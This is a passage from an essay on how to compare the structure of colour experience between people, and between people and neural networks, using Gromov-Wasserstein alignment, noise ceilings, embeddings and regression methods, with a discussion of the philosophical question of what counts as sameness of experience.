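| The order of all the distances | 2 | No |
| The order of distances that share a colour | 4 | Yes |
| The ring formed by linking the four closest pairs | 8 | Yes |
| The number of colours | 24 | Yes |

Swapping red with green and orange with blue would make the red–orange distance 4 instead of 2. Someone who compares distances, or ranks all six pairs, can detect this. But if people judge only which of two colours is more like a third, every answer stays the same. Red is still closest to orange, then to blue, then to green, and the other three colours also keep their original similarity rankings.

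The first two rows agree because a rearrangement of a finite set that preserves the ranking of its distances also preserves the distances themselves. It must send the closest pair to a pair at the same distance, the next closest likewise, and so on. Order equivalence therefore leaves no more inversions of a given finite set undetected than isometry does, even though it counts more pairs of different structures as the same.

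Topological equivalence ignores far more, including uneven stretching, so a half-turn counts as a symmetry of the hue circle even if one side has many more shades than the other. The theory of Oizumi and colleagues leaves room for inversion because it in general predicts only a shared topology for hue. They grant that perceptual spaces have pronounced asymmetries, and the symmetries in their theory may apply to only part of a perceptual space. A structuralist who wants asymmetries to rule out inversion therefore has to count more than topology as part of the structure.

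### When the stimuli are symmetric

An experimenter can create the same ambiguity by choosing stimuli that are too regular. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, examine nine saturated hues that Hirao and colleagues used in a brain-imaging dataset. The hues are equally spaced in HSV, which describes screen colours by hue, saturation and brightness. If experience had the geometry of HSV, these nine hues would form a perfect ring with 18 symmetries.

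A symmetry of a system rearranges its items without changing the distances between them. Applying one before matching the items to another system's leaves the Gromov-Wasserstein penalty the same, so every matching has others that fit exactly as well. More ratings can't separate these matchings, because they are tied even on the true distances. Adding hues from the same ring doesn't help either, since in HSV geometry the problem is just as bad with 72 evenly spaced hues as with six.

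Xu and Kanan found that a more thorough search did not solve the problem. On simulated data from a ring, increasing the number of starting points from 5 to 320 reduced the average displacement of an item from its correct partner only from 0.638 to 0.623. With the same amount of noise, the search matched nine irregularly placed items to their correct partners at every number of starting points tested.

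One can't reliably catch such designs in advance by calculating the smallest change that relabelling the stimuli can make to the distance table. In CIELAB, a version of the LAB colour space, this change is 0.0794 for the nine colours and only 0.0025 for the 93 colours that Kawakita and colleagues used. The larger set looks worse because it contains pairs of nearly identical colours. Swapping the colours in such a pair barely changes the table, but it also does little harm.

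Xu and Kanan's own diagnostic, the catastrophic cost, considers only relabellings that rename at least half of the stimuli, where a stimulus counts as renamed if it moves by more than a quarter of the largest distance in the set. The score is the lowest cost among these relabellings. In the worst case among three candidate colour geometries, the nine hues score 0 and the 93 colours score 0.33. Twelve evenly spaced orientations, directions of motion or musical tones also score 0 under the usual models of those experiences. A score of 0 proves that a design is ambiguous under the assumed geometry, but a higher score doesn't rule out ambiguity, because nobody can try every relabelling of a large set.

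People's similarity judgements are less symmetric than the design. The cost of rotating the nine hues is at most 0.003 in HSV but 0.26 in the human judgements, and with enough starting points the search recovered the correct matching every time. One likely reason is that a fully saturated yellow on a screen looks much lighter than a fully saturated blue, an asymmetry that Palmer uses to argue against Locke. These results are direct evidence that the circle of saturated hues is not rotationally symmetric for people. They are weaker evidence against large inversions in general, because the catastrophic cost for the human judgements is only 0.085.

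Xu and Kanan then tested whether better stimuli would help with image networks. From various layers of 12 networks, they took 93 sets of internal responses (a number unrelated to the 93 colours), split the units in each set into two halves, and aligned the halves without labels. Both halves belong to the same layer and respond to the same colours, so each colour should match itself. They chose the optimised colours from the candidate geometries alone, before looking at any network's responses. An alignment counted as a catastrophic failure if it misplaced at least half of the colours by more than a quarter of the set's diameter.

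| Nine colours shown | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced hues | 75.3% |
| Random draw from the whole colour solid | 15.1% |
| Chosen for a high catastrophic cost | 2.2% |

Switching from the ring to the optimised colours fixed 68 of the 93 alignments and broke none. The share of alignments that matched all nine colours correctly rose from 8.6 to 52.7 per cent, so even the best design often left small errors. The practical advice is to vary saturation and brightness as well as hue, though small random shifts may not be enough. With striped patterns at twelve orientations, slightly jittering the even spacing left alignment about as poor as before, while a clearly uneven set reduced catastrophic failures from 51.6 to 19.4 per cent.

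The choice of stimuli also affects how different the networks seem. The median distance between two networks' dissimilarity matrices (one minus their rank correlation) was 0.555 for the ring and 0.101 for the optimised colours. Two halves of a single layer often failed to align on the ring, so much of the apparent difference between networks probably came from instability within each one.

The size of the problem depends on the assumed geometry. Without HSV among the candidates, the nine hues score 0.040 instead of 0, and none of the 93 sets of network responses scored exactly 0. Xu and Kanan recommend planning for the worst case because an experimenter doesn't know the true geometry beforehand.

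Breaking the symmetry of the stimuli doesn't rule out Locke's inversion, however. Suppose colour space had a red–green symmetry, your experiences were inverted relative to mine, and we both rated an irregular set of colours. Our ratings would give the same distances, and the only perfect matching would pair each stimulus with itself, so the result would not reveal the inversion. An irregular set lets researchers identify which stimulus plays which role, but it can hide a symmetry of the underlying space. They can test for that symmetry by including each colour's counterpart under the proposed inversion, swapping the counterparts in one person's ratings, and checking whether the distances change by more than the noise.

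### Equal abilities, different similarities

Symmetry among stimuli can also make two systems look different even though they can do the same things. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows this with four neurons that respond to positions on a circle. Each neuron has a preferred position, responds less to positions further away, and does not respond beyond 90 degrees. The preferred positions are 90 degrees apart, and one can rotate all four together by any angle φ. A simple readout can recover the stimulus perfectly for every φ, but the inner product between the responses to stimuli at 0 and 90 degrees is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees. Labelled RSA would therefore give different geometries for these two systems.

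A label-free comparison would reveal a different problem. One such system could have neurons that prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another could have neurons that prefer 45, 135, 225 and 315. For the 24 hues, the distances in the two systems are the same except for a shift of three hues, so GWOT finds eight perfect matchings, none of which pairs any hue with itself. If red is at 0 degrees and orange at 45, one matching pairs red with orange. If felt similarity follows distances between neural responses, a structuralist has to accept that hues look different to the two systems, although both can do equally well on any task that treats all hues alike. The positions of the neurons may matter on a task where some hues are more important than others.

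The effect shrinks as more neurons with equally broad responses cover the circle. When the number of neurons *n* is a multiple of four, the similarity can vary over a range of (2/*n*) tan(π/*n*), which is 0.5 for four neurons, about 0.10 for eight and about 0.025 for 16. The effect remains large if the neurons respond only to narrow parts of the circle, or if training leaves few of them active. In one of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's simulations, a penalty on activity silenced all but four of 15 neurons.

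They also trained 1,000 networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. CKA between two networks fell as the difference in their neurons' preferred positions grew (*r* = −0.91), while the accuracy of the reproductions was unrelated to those positions. They found similar changes in standard image networks when they compared one network's responses to rotated pictures at different starting angles. This doesn't show that the differences are irrelevant to what the networks can do.

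Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't think RSA should always ignore these differences, because a researcher may want to know how individual neurons divide up the stimuli. A measure that ignored them would generally have to assume the symmetry of the stimuli. For hues, that would mean treating every rotation of the hue circle as equivalent, but human similarity judgements contradict this equivalence.

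## How much difference is compatible with sameness?

If you rate the dissimilarities between the same colours on two days, your two tables of ratings will differ a little, and another person's table will probably differ from yours by more. Under an exact criterion, such as isometry or order equivalence, nearly all of these tables would have different structures, even your own two. Researchers therefore need a tolerance, a limit on how much mismatch they will accept. To set it sensibly, they have to know how much of the mismatch is noise and how much is real variation between people.

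### Noise ceilings

A noise ceiling is the highest similarity score that the reliability of the data allows. One way to estimate reliability is to split the data in half. Suppose someone rates every pair of colours four times. A researcher averages two of the ratings for each pair to make one table and the other two to make a second, and finds that the tables have a correlation of 0.6. Each table uses only half the data, so 0.6 is too low an estimate for all four ratings together. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

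*R* = 2*r* / (1 + *r*),

where *r* is the correlation between the halves and *R* is the reliability of the full data. Here *R* is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. If the person repeated the whole experiment, the old and new tables should correlate at about 0.75.

Two people with exactly the same structure and a reliability of 0.75 each would also correlate at about 0.75. In general, if the noise in two tables is independent,

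observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂).

If the two people correlate at only 0.6, the estimated correlation between their underlying structures is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8, so noise explains only part of the mismatch. The same correction raises the correlation between typical and colour-blind groups in Kawakita and colleagues' example from 0.66 to only about 0.74.

When there are several people, researchers often estimate the ceiling from how well they agree with one another. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, define it as the average correlation that the true model would achieve with the individual tables. Nobody knows the true model, so they calculate two bounds:

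1. For the upper bound, they put everyone's table on a common scale, average the tables, and correlate each person's table with the average. No other table could do better on these data. The result is too high because the average includes each person's own noise.
2. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's table with the average of everyone else's. The result is too low because an average of a limited number of people is still noisy.

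Suppose that all *N* people have the same structure and that any two of their tables correlate at *r* because of independent noise. The true model would then achieve √*r*, and the bounds are

upper = √((1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*),

lower = *r*√((*N* − 1) / (1 + (*N* − 2)*r*)).

With *r* = 0.5, the true model would achieve 0.707, and the bounds close in on this figure as the number of people grows:

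| People | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| 12 | 0.677 | 0.736 |
| 100 | 0.704 | 0.711 |

Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and improving the experiment if the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* says that when a model reaches the ceiling, the data give no grounds for rejecting it, but more data might still reveal its faults.

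The same source notes that the ceiling is below 1 partly because people really differ. A model can therefore reach the ceiling by capturing only what people have in common. To find out how much of the disagreement is noise, researchers have to measure each person's reliability, as in the split-half example.

### Reliable but wrong

A measurement can be reliable and still be wrong, because a consistent error doesn't lower reliability. Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech models with the acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. They estimated that arrangement with software that finds the resonances of the speaker's vocal tract. The estimates had a median split-half reliability of 0.997 after the Spearman–Brown correction. But if the software consistently reported double the true frequency, the error would appear in both halves of the data and the reliability would stay just as high.

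Colour ratings can have the same problem. If someone's screen has a yellow tint, or they answer from what they know about colour names, both halves of their ratings will contain the same error. Collecting more ratings will make the table more reliable but won't bring it closer to the structure of the person's experience. Researchers can detect these errors only by changing the method, for example by using a different screen or a task where knowing colour names doesn't help.

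### Do children see colours as adults do?

A study of children shows how easily one can mistake noise for a difference in structure. In *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children*, Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) tested Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults. Participants used a computer or a touch screen to rate the similarity of nine colours on a four-point scale (Kyoto University, *Do you see what I see?*). About half of the three-year-olds tested on the touch-screen version finished it and gave reliable answers, so the results for that age come from the children who did best at the task.

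Moriguchi and colleagues found that the colour structures were very similar across ages and between the two countries, even though children's use of colour words changes a good deal as they grow up. They also found that ratings of some colour pairs shifted with age, which they took as a sign of subtle changes in structure.

In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) showed that noise could produce these shifts. They simulated each child by picking a random adult from the study and making that adult's ratings noisier. They replaced 20 per cent of the ratings of different colours with random ones for simulated three-year-olds, and 5 per cent for simulated twelve-year-olds. They also added variation to every rating, more for younger children. The simulated children all had an adult's structure, yet they showed the same changes with age as the real children.

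This happens because noise can't push a rating off the end of the scale. Suppose adults always give a certain pair the lowest rating, 1. A random answer on a four-point scale averages 2.5, so a child who sees the pair as adults do but answers at random 20 per cent of the time will average 1.3. With 5 per cent random answers, the average will be 1.075. As children get older, their ratings seem to approach the adult value, but only their consistency has changed.

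The simulation doesn't prove that children and adults have the same structure. The same noise could hide a small real change, and nine distinct colours are too few to test how finely children arrange similar shades. Bosten and Franklin also conclude that the rating task can't isolate processes specific to the experience of colour. Models of basic colour signals early in the visual system can account well for such similarity ratings, and a change at any stage of that system could affect the ratings.

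### Real differences between people

Some differences between adults are too consistent to be noise. Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, collected similarity judgements of 58 colours shown in threes. They fitted a three-dimensional map to some of each participant's answers and used it to predict the rest. A person's own map predicted them better than other people's maps did (*p* < 0.0001), and better than the standard colour space CIELAB (*p* < 0.0005). If everyone had the same structure and the maps differed only through noise, other people's maps should on average have predicted them just as well.

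The maps also fell into two clusters, one with more distinct colour categories and one with more continuous colours. This might reflect two kinds of colour experience or two ways of doing the task. Someone who relies on colour names will also do so in the left-out answers, so a personal map can predict those answers whether it captures how colours look or a habit of judgement.

Known biological differences can cause real variation between people. *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation* describes two people who agree that light with a wavelength of 500 nanometres is unique green but disagree about whether 490 or 510 is closer to it. Differences in the pigments that filter light inside the eye, the numbers of each type of cone and past visual experience could all contribute. The two people would fail order equivalence even if neither made an error.

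People's brain responses to colour also have a good deal in common. Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels (2025) scanned the brains of 15 people with normal colour vision while they looked at moving rings of red, green or yellow. According to ZME Science, the researchers used responses to black-and-white checkerboards to align the participants' visual areas, then trained a program on some participants' responses to colour. The program could predict which colours other participants were seeing. The University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* reports that the layout of colour responses differs between brain areas but is consistent across people.

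For a structuralist, this is evidence of a shared location, and much weaker evidence of a shared structure. Three colours have only three distances between them, and a program can tell colours apart from responses that don't reproduce the hue circle, as Brouwer and Heeger found in V1. Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way* adds that the study used only two brightness levels and that this kind of scan measures activity over millimetres of tissue, so it may miss finer detail. Bannert says the result doesn't show that red looks the same to two people.

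Studies of group averages can't measure how much individuals differ. Suppose half of a population rates red–orange as 2 and the other half rates it as 6. If two random groups of 128 people rate the pair, both averages will be close to 4, and the two will typically differ by about a quarter of a point, although nobody rated the pair 4. The groups will seem to share a structure that none of their members has. In the study by Kawakita and colleagues, different people also rated different pairs, so individual differences would have shown up as extra noise in a group's table.

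They estimate that comparing two individuals without labels would take more than 4,000 ratings from each, almost all of the 4,371 pairs. At five seconds per rating, that is about five and a half hours per person. The estimate is rough and based on pooled groups. A single observer might need fewer ratings, since differences between people would no longer add noise, or more if they got tired. Zimnicki and Rogers could use individual data because they kept the colour labels and assumed three dimensions, so that 167 numbers fix the relative positions of all 58 colours.

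### Using human variation as a threshold

If people's colour structures differ and we still say that people share a colour structure, it seems unfair to demand a closer match from a machine. One could therefore propose that a machine shares the human structure if it differs from people no more than they differ from one another. Researchers could measure this threshold, and they wouldn't have to decide in advance whether a correlation of, say, 0.8 is high.

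But the comparison has to allow for noise, because a machine that always gives the same answers has an advantage. Suppose that all people have the same structure but each person's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, so that any two people correlate at 0.5. A noiseless machine whose structure correlates with this shared structure at only 0.71 would also score 0.71 × √0.5, or 0.5, with each person. It would pass the test even though its structure differs from the one all people share. Nili and colleagues warn against formally comparing how well tables fit the data if the tables contain different amounts of noise.

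The threshold also depends on which people are included. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports a correlation of 0.57 between the ratings of typical and colour-blind people. If that difference is acceptable, even RGB passes, since its correlation with typical people was 0.60. Noise probably lowered the 0.57 somewhat, because the colour-blind group was smaller. But if the threshold is based only on people with typical vision, colour-blind people may fail a test of whether they share the "human" structure.

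The choice of measure matters as well, since GPT-4 was within the human range by correlation but outside it by matching rate. Its correlation with colour-blind people was 0.67, higher than the correlation between typical and colour-blind people. But a label-free comparison matched only one of the 93 colours correctly between GPT-4 and the colour-blind group, compared with seven between the typical and colour-blind groups.

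Even with a fixed population and measure, a machine can be within the average spread and still differ from people in a way that no person does. Suppose people rate how different the colours are in each of 100 pairs, with 0 meaning identical, and each rating is randomly one point above or below the population average for that pair. The squared differences between two people then add up to 200 on average. Suppose a machine gives exactly the average rating for 99 pairs but rates red and green 0, while every person rates them 8 or 10. Its squared differences from any person add up to 163 (99 + 64) or 199 (99 + 100), so it is closer to every person than two people are to each other on average.

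This is possible because a machine that matches the average on everything has a total of only 100, which leaves room for one huge error. A better test would also measure the machine's largest single deviation, which researchers could compare with each person's largest deviation from everyone else. Requiring every rating to be within the normal range would be too strict, because 93 colours make 4,278 pairs, and if the range for each pair covers 95 per cent of people, an ordinary person will fall outside it on about 214 of them. Comparing largest deviations would catch the machine that confuses red with green, but it would still need a cut-off.

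### Why "similar enough" can't define sameness

Any cut-off above zero creates a logical problem. Identity is transitive, which means that if your experience of orange is the same as mine, and mine is the same as a third person's, then yours is the same as that person's. "Similar enough" doesn't have this property. Suppose three people rate how different orange looks from red and from yellow, and we count two people as having the same structure if no rating differs by more than 1:

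| | Orange–red | Orange–yellow |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 3 | 5 |
| **Ben** | 4 | 4 |
| **Chloe** | 5 | 3 |

Ana matches Ben and Ben matches Chloe, but Ana and Chloe differ by 2 on both pairs. Ana's orange is closer to red and Chloe's is closer to yellow. If a match within the tolerance meant having the same experience, Ana's orange would have to be the same as Chloe's, because both would be the same as Ben's. But the test counts them as different. A smaller tolerance wouldn't help, since one could link Ana to Chloe through more people, each differing less from the next.

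Such chains may well exist. Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026) reports that Tsuchiya has found "intermediate forms" of visual experience in participants who fall between different ways of perceiving colours. If there are enough such people, a series of matches could connect a person with typical vision to someone who can hardly tell red from green.

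One could borrow Clark's rule for colour chips and require two people to be within the tolerance of exactly the same other people. That relation is transitive, but it makes sameness of experience depend on who else exists. Ana and Ben might count as having the same experience of orange until Chloe is born, if she is within the tolerance of Ana but not of Ben. If the comparison includes every possible structure instead, the requirement amounts to an exact match, because whenever two people differ at all, some third structure will be within the tolerance of one but not of the other.

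Clusters like those that Zimnicki and Rogers found might offer another way to avoid this problem. If the members of each cluster were all within the tolerance of one another, and of nobody outside it, matching would be transitive in that population. But a few people who fell between the clusters could make it intransitive again, and people in the same cluster would still differ from one another.

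A structuralist can avoid the problem by defining sameness as an exact match between the true structures and using the tolerance only to judge evidence. Evidence doesn't have to be transitive, since noisy data may fail to distinguish Ana from Ben, or Ben from Chloe, and still distinguish Ana from Chloe. Oizumi and colleagues say that, to conclude that two people's structures are equivalent, researchers must show that the whole structures "align very well". This is best understood as a claim that very good alignment can be evidence of equivalence, not as a definition of equivalence.

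On this definition, two people with typical vision probably never have exactly the same colour experience. If Allen is right about holism, even a small difference between two people's reds would affect all their other colours. Structuralists can make this easier to accept by treating sameness of experience as a matter of degree, so that a small difference between two people's reds makes their blues only very slightly different. Moving one of 93 colours changes at most 92 of the 4,278 distances between them, or about 2 per cent, and each of the other colours keeps 91 of its 92 distances.

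## What if the human structure is only part of a larger one?

A bird with four types of cone cell, or a network with thousands of units, may distinguish more colours than a person can. If so, its structure doesn't match the human one by any criterion from isometry down to one-to-one matching. But it might still contain an exact copy of the human structure, and a structuralist has to decide whether that would be enough for the two systems to share experiences.

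### Isomorphisms, homomorphisms and embeddings

In these diagrams, the colours are experiences and the numbers are states of a brain or network:

| Map | Diagram | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphism | red ↔ 1, orange ↔ 2, green ↔ 3 | Nothing left over, and no shared partners |
| Surjective homomorphism | 1 → red, 2 → red, 3 → orange, 4 → green | Several states may share an experience, but every experience has a state |
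| Embedding | red → 1, orange → 2, green → 3, with 4 and 5 unused | The larger structure may have items left over |

For distances, a map *f* is an embedding if *d*′(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) = *d*(*a*, *b*) for every pair of items *a* and *b* in the smaller structure. This definition places no condition on the rest of the larger structure.

Lyre requires a surjective homomorphism from neural states to experiences. Such a map can't preserve every neural distance, because two states that both produce red may be some distance apart, while red is at distance 0 from itself. Kleiner thinks researchers who speak of an isomorphism between experience and the brain really mean an embedding, since the brain has far more structure than experience. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* similarly describes a mapping from the structures of experience to a subset of neural structures.

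All these maps connect one person's experiences with that person's brain. Lyre is stricter about comparing the experiences themselves. As a holist, he counts two quality spaces as identical if they are isomorphic, but not if one person's colours can merely be embedded in another's.

### A tetrachromat's colours

Most people are trichromats, with three types of cone. Suppose a tetrachromat has these three types and a fourth, and her brain uses the extra signal. Lyre mentions that a mixture of red light at 620 nanometres and green light at 530 looks the same yellow as pure light at 580 to a typical person. The fourth cone might respond differently to the mixture and the pure light, so that she sees two yellows where you see one. Her colours then map onto yours by a surjective homomorphism. To embed your colours in hers as a slice, we would have to choose one of her yellows, one of her oranges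 and so on, and the lights you both see don't determine which to choose.

Suppose some selection of her colours preserves all the distances between yours. If the relations among those colours fix their character, she has all your colours and some extra ones. If a colour's character instead depends on its relations to everything else in the space, her extra colours make all the others different from yours.

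Fleming and Shea illustrate the two positions with a thermometer and a phone map. The mercury in a thermometer indicates one temperature on an ordered scale, but it does not represent the rest of the scale. The whole-structure view treats experiencing red like the blue dot on a phone's map. The dot represents where you are in relation to everything else on the screen, so a larger map would change what the dot represents.

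The claim that relations among the embedded items are sufficient for sameness has a logical problem. Suppose a small system has three shades at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and a larger system has six, at 0, 1, 3, 10, 11 and 13. The small structure embeds in the larger one twice, with every distance equal. Its first shade would be the same as the larger system's shades at both 0 and 10. Those two shades would then have to be the same, but they are 10 apart. Requiring the larger system to contain only one copy would avoid this, but then adding a second copy far away would change which experiences count as shared, so their character would depend on the rest of the space after all.

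Fleming and Shea's instantiated-relations view avoids the problem because it allows a colour to have an intrinsic character as well as relations to other colours that the person is experiencing. The shades at 0 and 10 can then differ intrinsically. But on this view, structure no longer determines what an experience is like.

The whole-structure view has a different problem. It seems to imply that two people with different quality spaces share no experiences. Lyre compares a quality space to an elastic web, in which adding or removing a single node can change large parts of the whole. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made a similar objection to holism about word meaning, arguing that people with slightly different beliefs could never reliably share a meaning. Lyre accepts that quality spaces probably vary a good deal within a species, and doesn't regard this as an objection.

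Treating sameness as a matter of degree helps less here than it did with small differences between people. If the tetrachromat sees 930 colours, ten for each of your 93, each colour in her space has 929 distances to the others. For a colour you both see, your space contains only 92 of those distances, or about 10 per cent, even though those 92 are the same in both spaces. A holist could give the new distances less weight if most of the new colours are close variants of the old ones, but would have to justify the particular weights.

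Researchers can leave this dispute open and still compare structures. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* (Kob, 2023) defends structuralism as a method partly independent of any claim about the nature of experience. A researcher who takes this approach can report that one structure embeds in another without claiming that the corresponding experiences are the same.

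### New flavours and lost colours

Tasting durian for the first time need not change a person's flavour space, even on the whole-structure view, because the space already includes flavours the person could taste but hasn't yet. But learning to distinguish two wines that used to taste the same does change it. If the distances among the person's other flavours stay the same, the old arrangement of those flavours is embedded in the new space. A holist must then say that coffee tastes at least slightly different to this person, while someone who thinks only the relations among the old flavours matter can say that it tastes the same as before.

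Similarity ratings can't settle the matter, because in this case the taster rates the old flavours against each other the same way before and after training. If training changed those ratings, both sides could agree that the old flavours had changed. The taster might compare coffee now with coffee as they remember it, but the memory may have changed too.

Lyre gives an example from hearing. As people age, they stop hearing the highest pitches. He claims that a pitch that now seems very high to an older person seemed at most high when they were young, and that people rarely notice the change because the whole structure has shifted. But they would also not notice a change if the pitch sounded the same as before. Older people may just call whatever is near the top of their range "very high".

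Losing part of colour vision in only one eye seems to offer a better test. Someone who could no longer tell red from green with the left eye could look at a blue patch with each eye in turn. If the blue looked the same, this would seem to count against holism. But a holist can answer that both eyes serve one mind, which can still experience red and green, so both blues belong to the same quality space.

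Fleming and Shea suggest distinguishing the two views by using training or brain stimulation to alter the neural activity space. For example, researchers could change the responses to reds and ask whether blue looks different. A change in blue would support the whole-structure view only if the intervention had left the responses to blue and its neighbours unchanged. If nobody reported a change, a defender of that view could still say that it was too small or too uniform to notice.

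### Why it is easy to find human colours in a large network

Most of a network's thousands of dimensions may concern shapes or textures, so they don't make it a tetrachromat with thousands of extra kinds of colour. Fleming and Shea suggest that if people can't make consistent similarity judgements across two kinds of experience, such as size and colour, the two probably don't share a quality space. Lyre thinks that holism extends across the senses in principle, but that the senses usually influence each other only weakly. So a holist need not treat every additional dimension as a reason to think that the network's colours differ from ours.

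The more immediate problem is that large spaces make embeddings easy to find. Any space with three or more dimensions can contain a copy of any three-dimensional arrangement. If researchers may choose any points in a network's space, they can fit human colour space into almost every network. Kob notes that a system's wiring confines its activity to a limited region, called the neural manifold, so many of those points may be states the network never enters. Researchers should at least use the network's actual responses to the colours.

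Even then, a flexible map can produce a match, for the same reason that canonical correlation analysis can't tell very wide systems apart. Let *X* contain the network's responses to *n* colours, with one row per colour and one column per unit, and let *Y* contain the colours' positions in a human map. If the rows of *X* are linearly independent, which requires at least as many units as colours, then the weights

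*W* = *X*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ)⁻¹*Y*

give *XW* = *Y* exactly, whatever positions *Y* contains. With 93 colours and 4,096 units, there are 4,096 weights for each human dimension and only 93 positions to match. The fit would be just as perfect if someone had shuffled the colour names.

Suppose a network has three units, each responding to one colour, so it responds with (1, 0, 0) to red, (0, 1, 0) to orange and (0, 0, 1) to green. All three colours are equally far apart in this network. In the ratings used earlier, the colours fit on a line with red at 0, orange at 2 and green at 9. Weights of 0, 2 and 9 on the three units reproduce this arrangement perfectly. Weights of 0, 9 and 2 reproduce an arrangement with orange and green swapped, so red is closer to green than to orange. The network's own distances give no reason to prefer either arrangement, and the researcher has supplied all the structure by choosing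 the weights. This is Newman's objection again, because the weights determine what counts as distance.

Testing the weights on a colour left out of the fitting can reveal the problem. Suppose people place a reddish orange at 1, and the network responds to it with (0.5, 0.5, 0). The first set of weights correctly predicts 1, but the second predicts 4.5, which is wrong if the swapped arrangement leaves reddish orange at 1.

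With 93 colours, a researcher could fit the weights on 70 and test them on the other 23. But if the test colours lie between colours used for fitting, almost any system that responds smoothly to light may predict them well. A harder test is to leave out a whole region, such as all the purples, and check whether the network predicts their positions better than the screen's red, green and blue values do.

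### One-way regression

Yamins and Nayebi describe a common method for comparing networks with brains. Researchers use a small part of the brain data to fit each recorded response as a weighted sum of network units. If the weights then predict the remaining data, the network contains the brain's responses up to a linear map. The method does not penalise the network for anything else it contains.

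The direction of the regression therefore matters. In the earlier example of two colour systems, the one with both lightness and hue predicts all the variation in the one with lightness alone, but the lightness-only system cannot predict hue. A researcher who wants to know whether two systems share a structure, and not just whether one contains the other, should run the regression both ways.

Yamins and Nayebi's definition of weak alignment is stricter than ordinary regression. It requires an injective map, which never sends two different states to the same state, so one can also recover the first system's responses from the second's.

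Yamins and Nayebi reject the suggestion that networks fit brain data merely because they have so many dimensions. Early layers tend to match early areas of the cortex best, and later layers match later areas. A large number of dimensions wouldn't explain that order by itself, which is good evidence that the fits are not all trivial. But they note that untrained networks often predict brain responses well above chance, so a trained network should have to predict them better than an untrained one with the same design.

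### Looking for a partial match

Ordinary GWOT is a poor test for an embedding because it requires every item to be matched. If one person has three colours and another has five, the extra two must receive some of the weight even if the other three match perfectly. Houry and colleagues mention that ordinary optimal transport, which matches points in a shared space, has versions that relax this requirement to deal with outliers and uneven sampling. One can relax GWOT in the same way.

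Partial GWOT leaves some of the weight unmatched. To look for an embedding of *n* colours in a larger set, one can require each row of the transport plan to sum to 1/*n* but let each column sum to anything from 0 to 1/*n*. Every colour in the smaller system must then have a partner, but a colour in the larger system need not have one. If no two different colours are at distance 0, the penalty is 0 only when the smaller structure embeds in the larger one with all distances preserved.

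Unbalanced GWOT replaces the fixed totals with a penalty for departing from them, and a parameter λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is high, the method behaves like ordinary GWOT. If it is low, the matching can leave out items that don't fit or give several items the same partner. This could be useful for comparing typical and colour-blind people. Kawakita and colleagues' low matching rate between the two groups doesn't show whether the colour-blind structure resembles part of the typical one, because their method had to spread the weight equally over all 93 colours on both sides.

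A method that may leave out items on both sides can make any two systems match. If it keeps only one colour from each system, the match is always perfect, because there are no distances to compare. Researchers should therefore report how much of each structure the match includes, and choose λ or the unmatched share before seeing the result.

Regularised linear maps restrict the weights instead of the items. Ridge regression, a common version, minimises

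‖*XW* − *Y*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²,

so that large weights count against a fit. This discourages maps that greatly magnify tiny differences between the network's responses. It doesn't replace a test on new colours. In the three-colour network, setting λ to 1 halves all the weights, which spoils the human arrangement and the swapped one equally.

Another way to limit the map is to compare only a few directions in the network's space, but the choice of directions matters. Projecting the three equally distant colours onto the direction (0, 2, 9) puts them in exactly the human proportions, without stretching anything. So a researcher who searches for the directions that look most human can find a match as easily as one who fits weights. Principal component analysis, which Brouwer and Heeger used on V4, avoids this because it doesn't use the human data. But Kob warns that the brain may not operate on the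 components that the analyst keeps. Someone who tries every set of three from the first ten components has 120 chances to find a good match, and should allow for this when judging the best one.

A slice of a larger structure is more informative if the system uses it. Lyre imagines a pattern in someone's brain that happens to have the same layout as a crater on the moon. The pattern doesn't represent the crater if the person has never been there or used the resemblance. Likewise, a colour-like arrangement that plays no part in what a network does may be a coincidence. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, go further and argue that the computations surrounding an activity space determine its dimensions, and therefore the content of experience.

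Yamins and Nayebi make this idea precise for individual units. In a network whose units output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, a unit counts as used if its input crosses zero during the task and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. A similar test for a slice that spans many units is to remove its variation and see whether the network's judgements of colour similarity change. Removing a random slice with the same amount of variation provides a control, since almost any large disturbance will affect the output.

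## Which geometry of a model should be compared?

Researchers who compare a network with people rarely check which part of its activity the network uses, and they have many parts to choose from. A network processes a colour in successive layers, each with its own units, and one can turn its responses into many different dissimilarity matrices. Before applying RSA, CKA or any other measure, a researcher has to make at least these choices:

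| Choice | Example with colours |
|---|---|
| Stimuli | Nine saturated hues, or 93 colours that also vary in lightness and saturation |
| Grouping | Each shade as a separate item, or all reds averaged into one |
| Layer | An early, middle or final layer |
| Pooling | Average activity over a whole colour description, or only at its last word |
| Distance | Straight-line distance, or the angle between two responses |
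| Source | Internal activity, or ratings that the model gives when asked |

Any of these choices can remove part of a structure. For example, the angle between two responses doesn't depend on how strong they are. If a dark red and a light red produce the same pattern of activity at different strengths, the angle between the two responses is 0, and the difference in lightness is lost.

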